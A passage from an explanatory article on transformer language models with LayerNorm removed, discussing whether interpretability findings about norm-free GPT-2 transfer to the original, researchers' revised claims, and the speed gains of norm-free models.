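The model without LayerNorm is also a better stand-in for the original on some questions than on others. The measured differences are largest in the first position's vector and in the model's confidence, so a theorem about either would be a poor guide to the original. A theorem about how a head links two pieces of a word is more likely to carry over. Even that theorem might not hold for the original, because fine-tuning alone changes the model. The confidence neurons lost some of their effect even in the control, which was fine-tuned but kept LayerNorm.

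Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using their models as proxies. They have also narrowed their main claim, which in the 2025 version was that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The newer claim fits the evidence better, since a model can use LayerNorm even if it could learn to do without it.

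Heimersheim regards it as an open question whether findings about a norm-free GPT-2 apply to the original. Heimersheim also argues that, because nobody fully understands any capable language model, a complete account of the norm-free one would be valuable even if it did not apply to the original.

The problem of transfer disappears if people use the norm-free model itself. Speed is one reason to do so. Kanavalau and colleagues measured 15% to 18% faster text generation in a model with 30 million parameters after removing and folding all but the final normalization. Heimersheim does not expect developers of leading models to accept the higher loss. Accepting it could be worthwhile for a small model used where a guarantee matters more than a few hundredths of loss, if someone first deals with rare inputs like the three that broke GPT-2 XL.
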